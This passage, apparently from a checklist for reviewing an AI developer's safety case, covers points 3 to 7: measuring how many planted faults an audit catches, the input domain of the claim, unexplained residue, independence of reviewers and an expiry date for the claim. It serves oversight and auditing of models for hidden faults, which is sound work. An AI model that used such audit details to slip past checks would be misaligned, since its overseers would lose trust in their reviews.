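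3. Sensitivity and its source. Find out how many planted faults the search caught, how the team planted them, and whether it counted every copy. Also ask how much the team allows for natural faults being harder to find. Without a measured sensitivity, a clean result should change your view very little.
4. Input domain. Check that an outsider could apply the rule for which inputs the claim covers. Then ask what share of real inputs falls outside it, and what happens to them.
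5. Treatment of the residue. Find out whether the team has limited the effect of the unexplained part, tested it, or ignored it. An average reconstruction error isn't such a limit.
6. Independence of the evidence. Look for a shared dictionary, training text, auditor or blind spot. Ask also who paid the outside reviewers, what they could inspect, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.
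7. Expiry date. The case should name the exact version of the model, the date the claim ends, and the events that would end it sooner, such as an update or a new kind of user. It should also name someone with the power to withdraw the claim and say how quickly that person must act.
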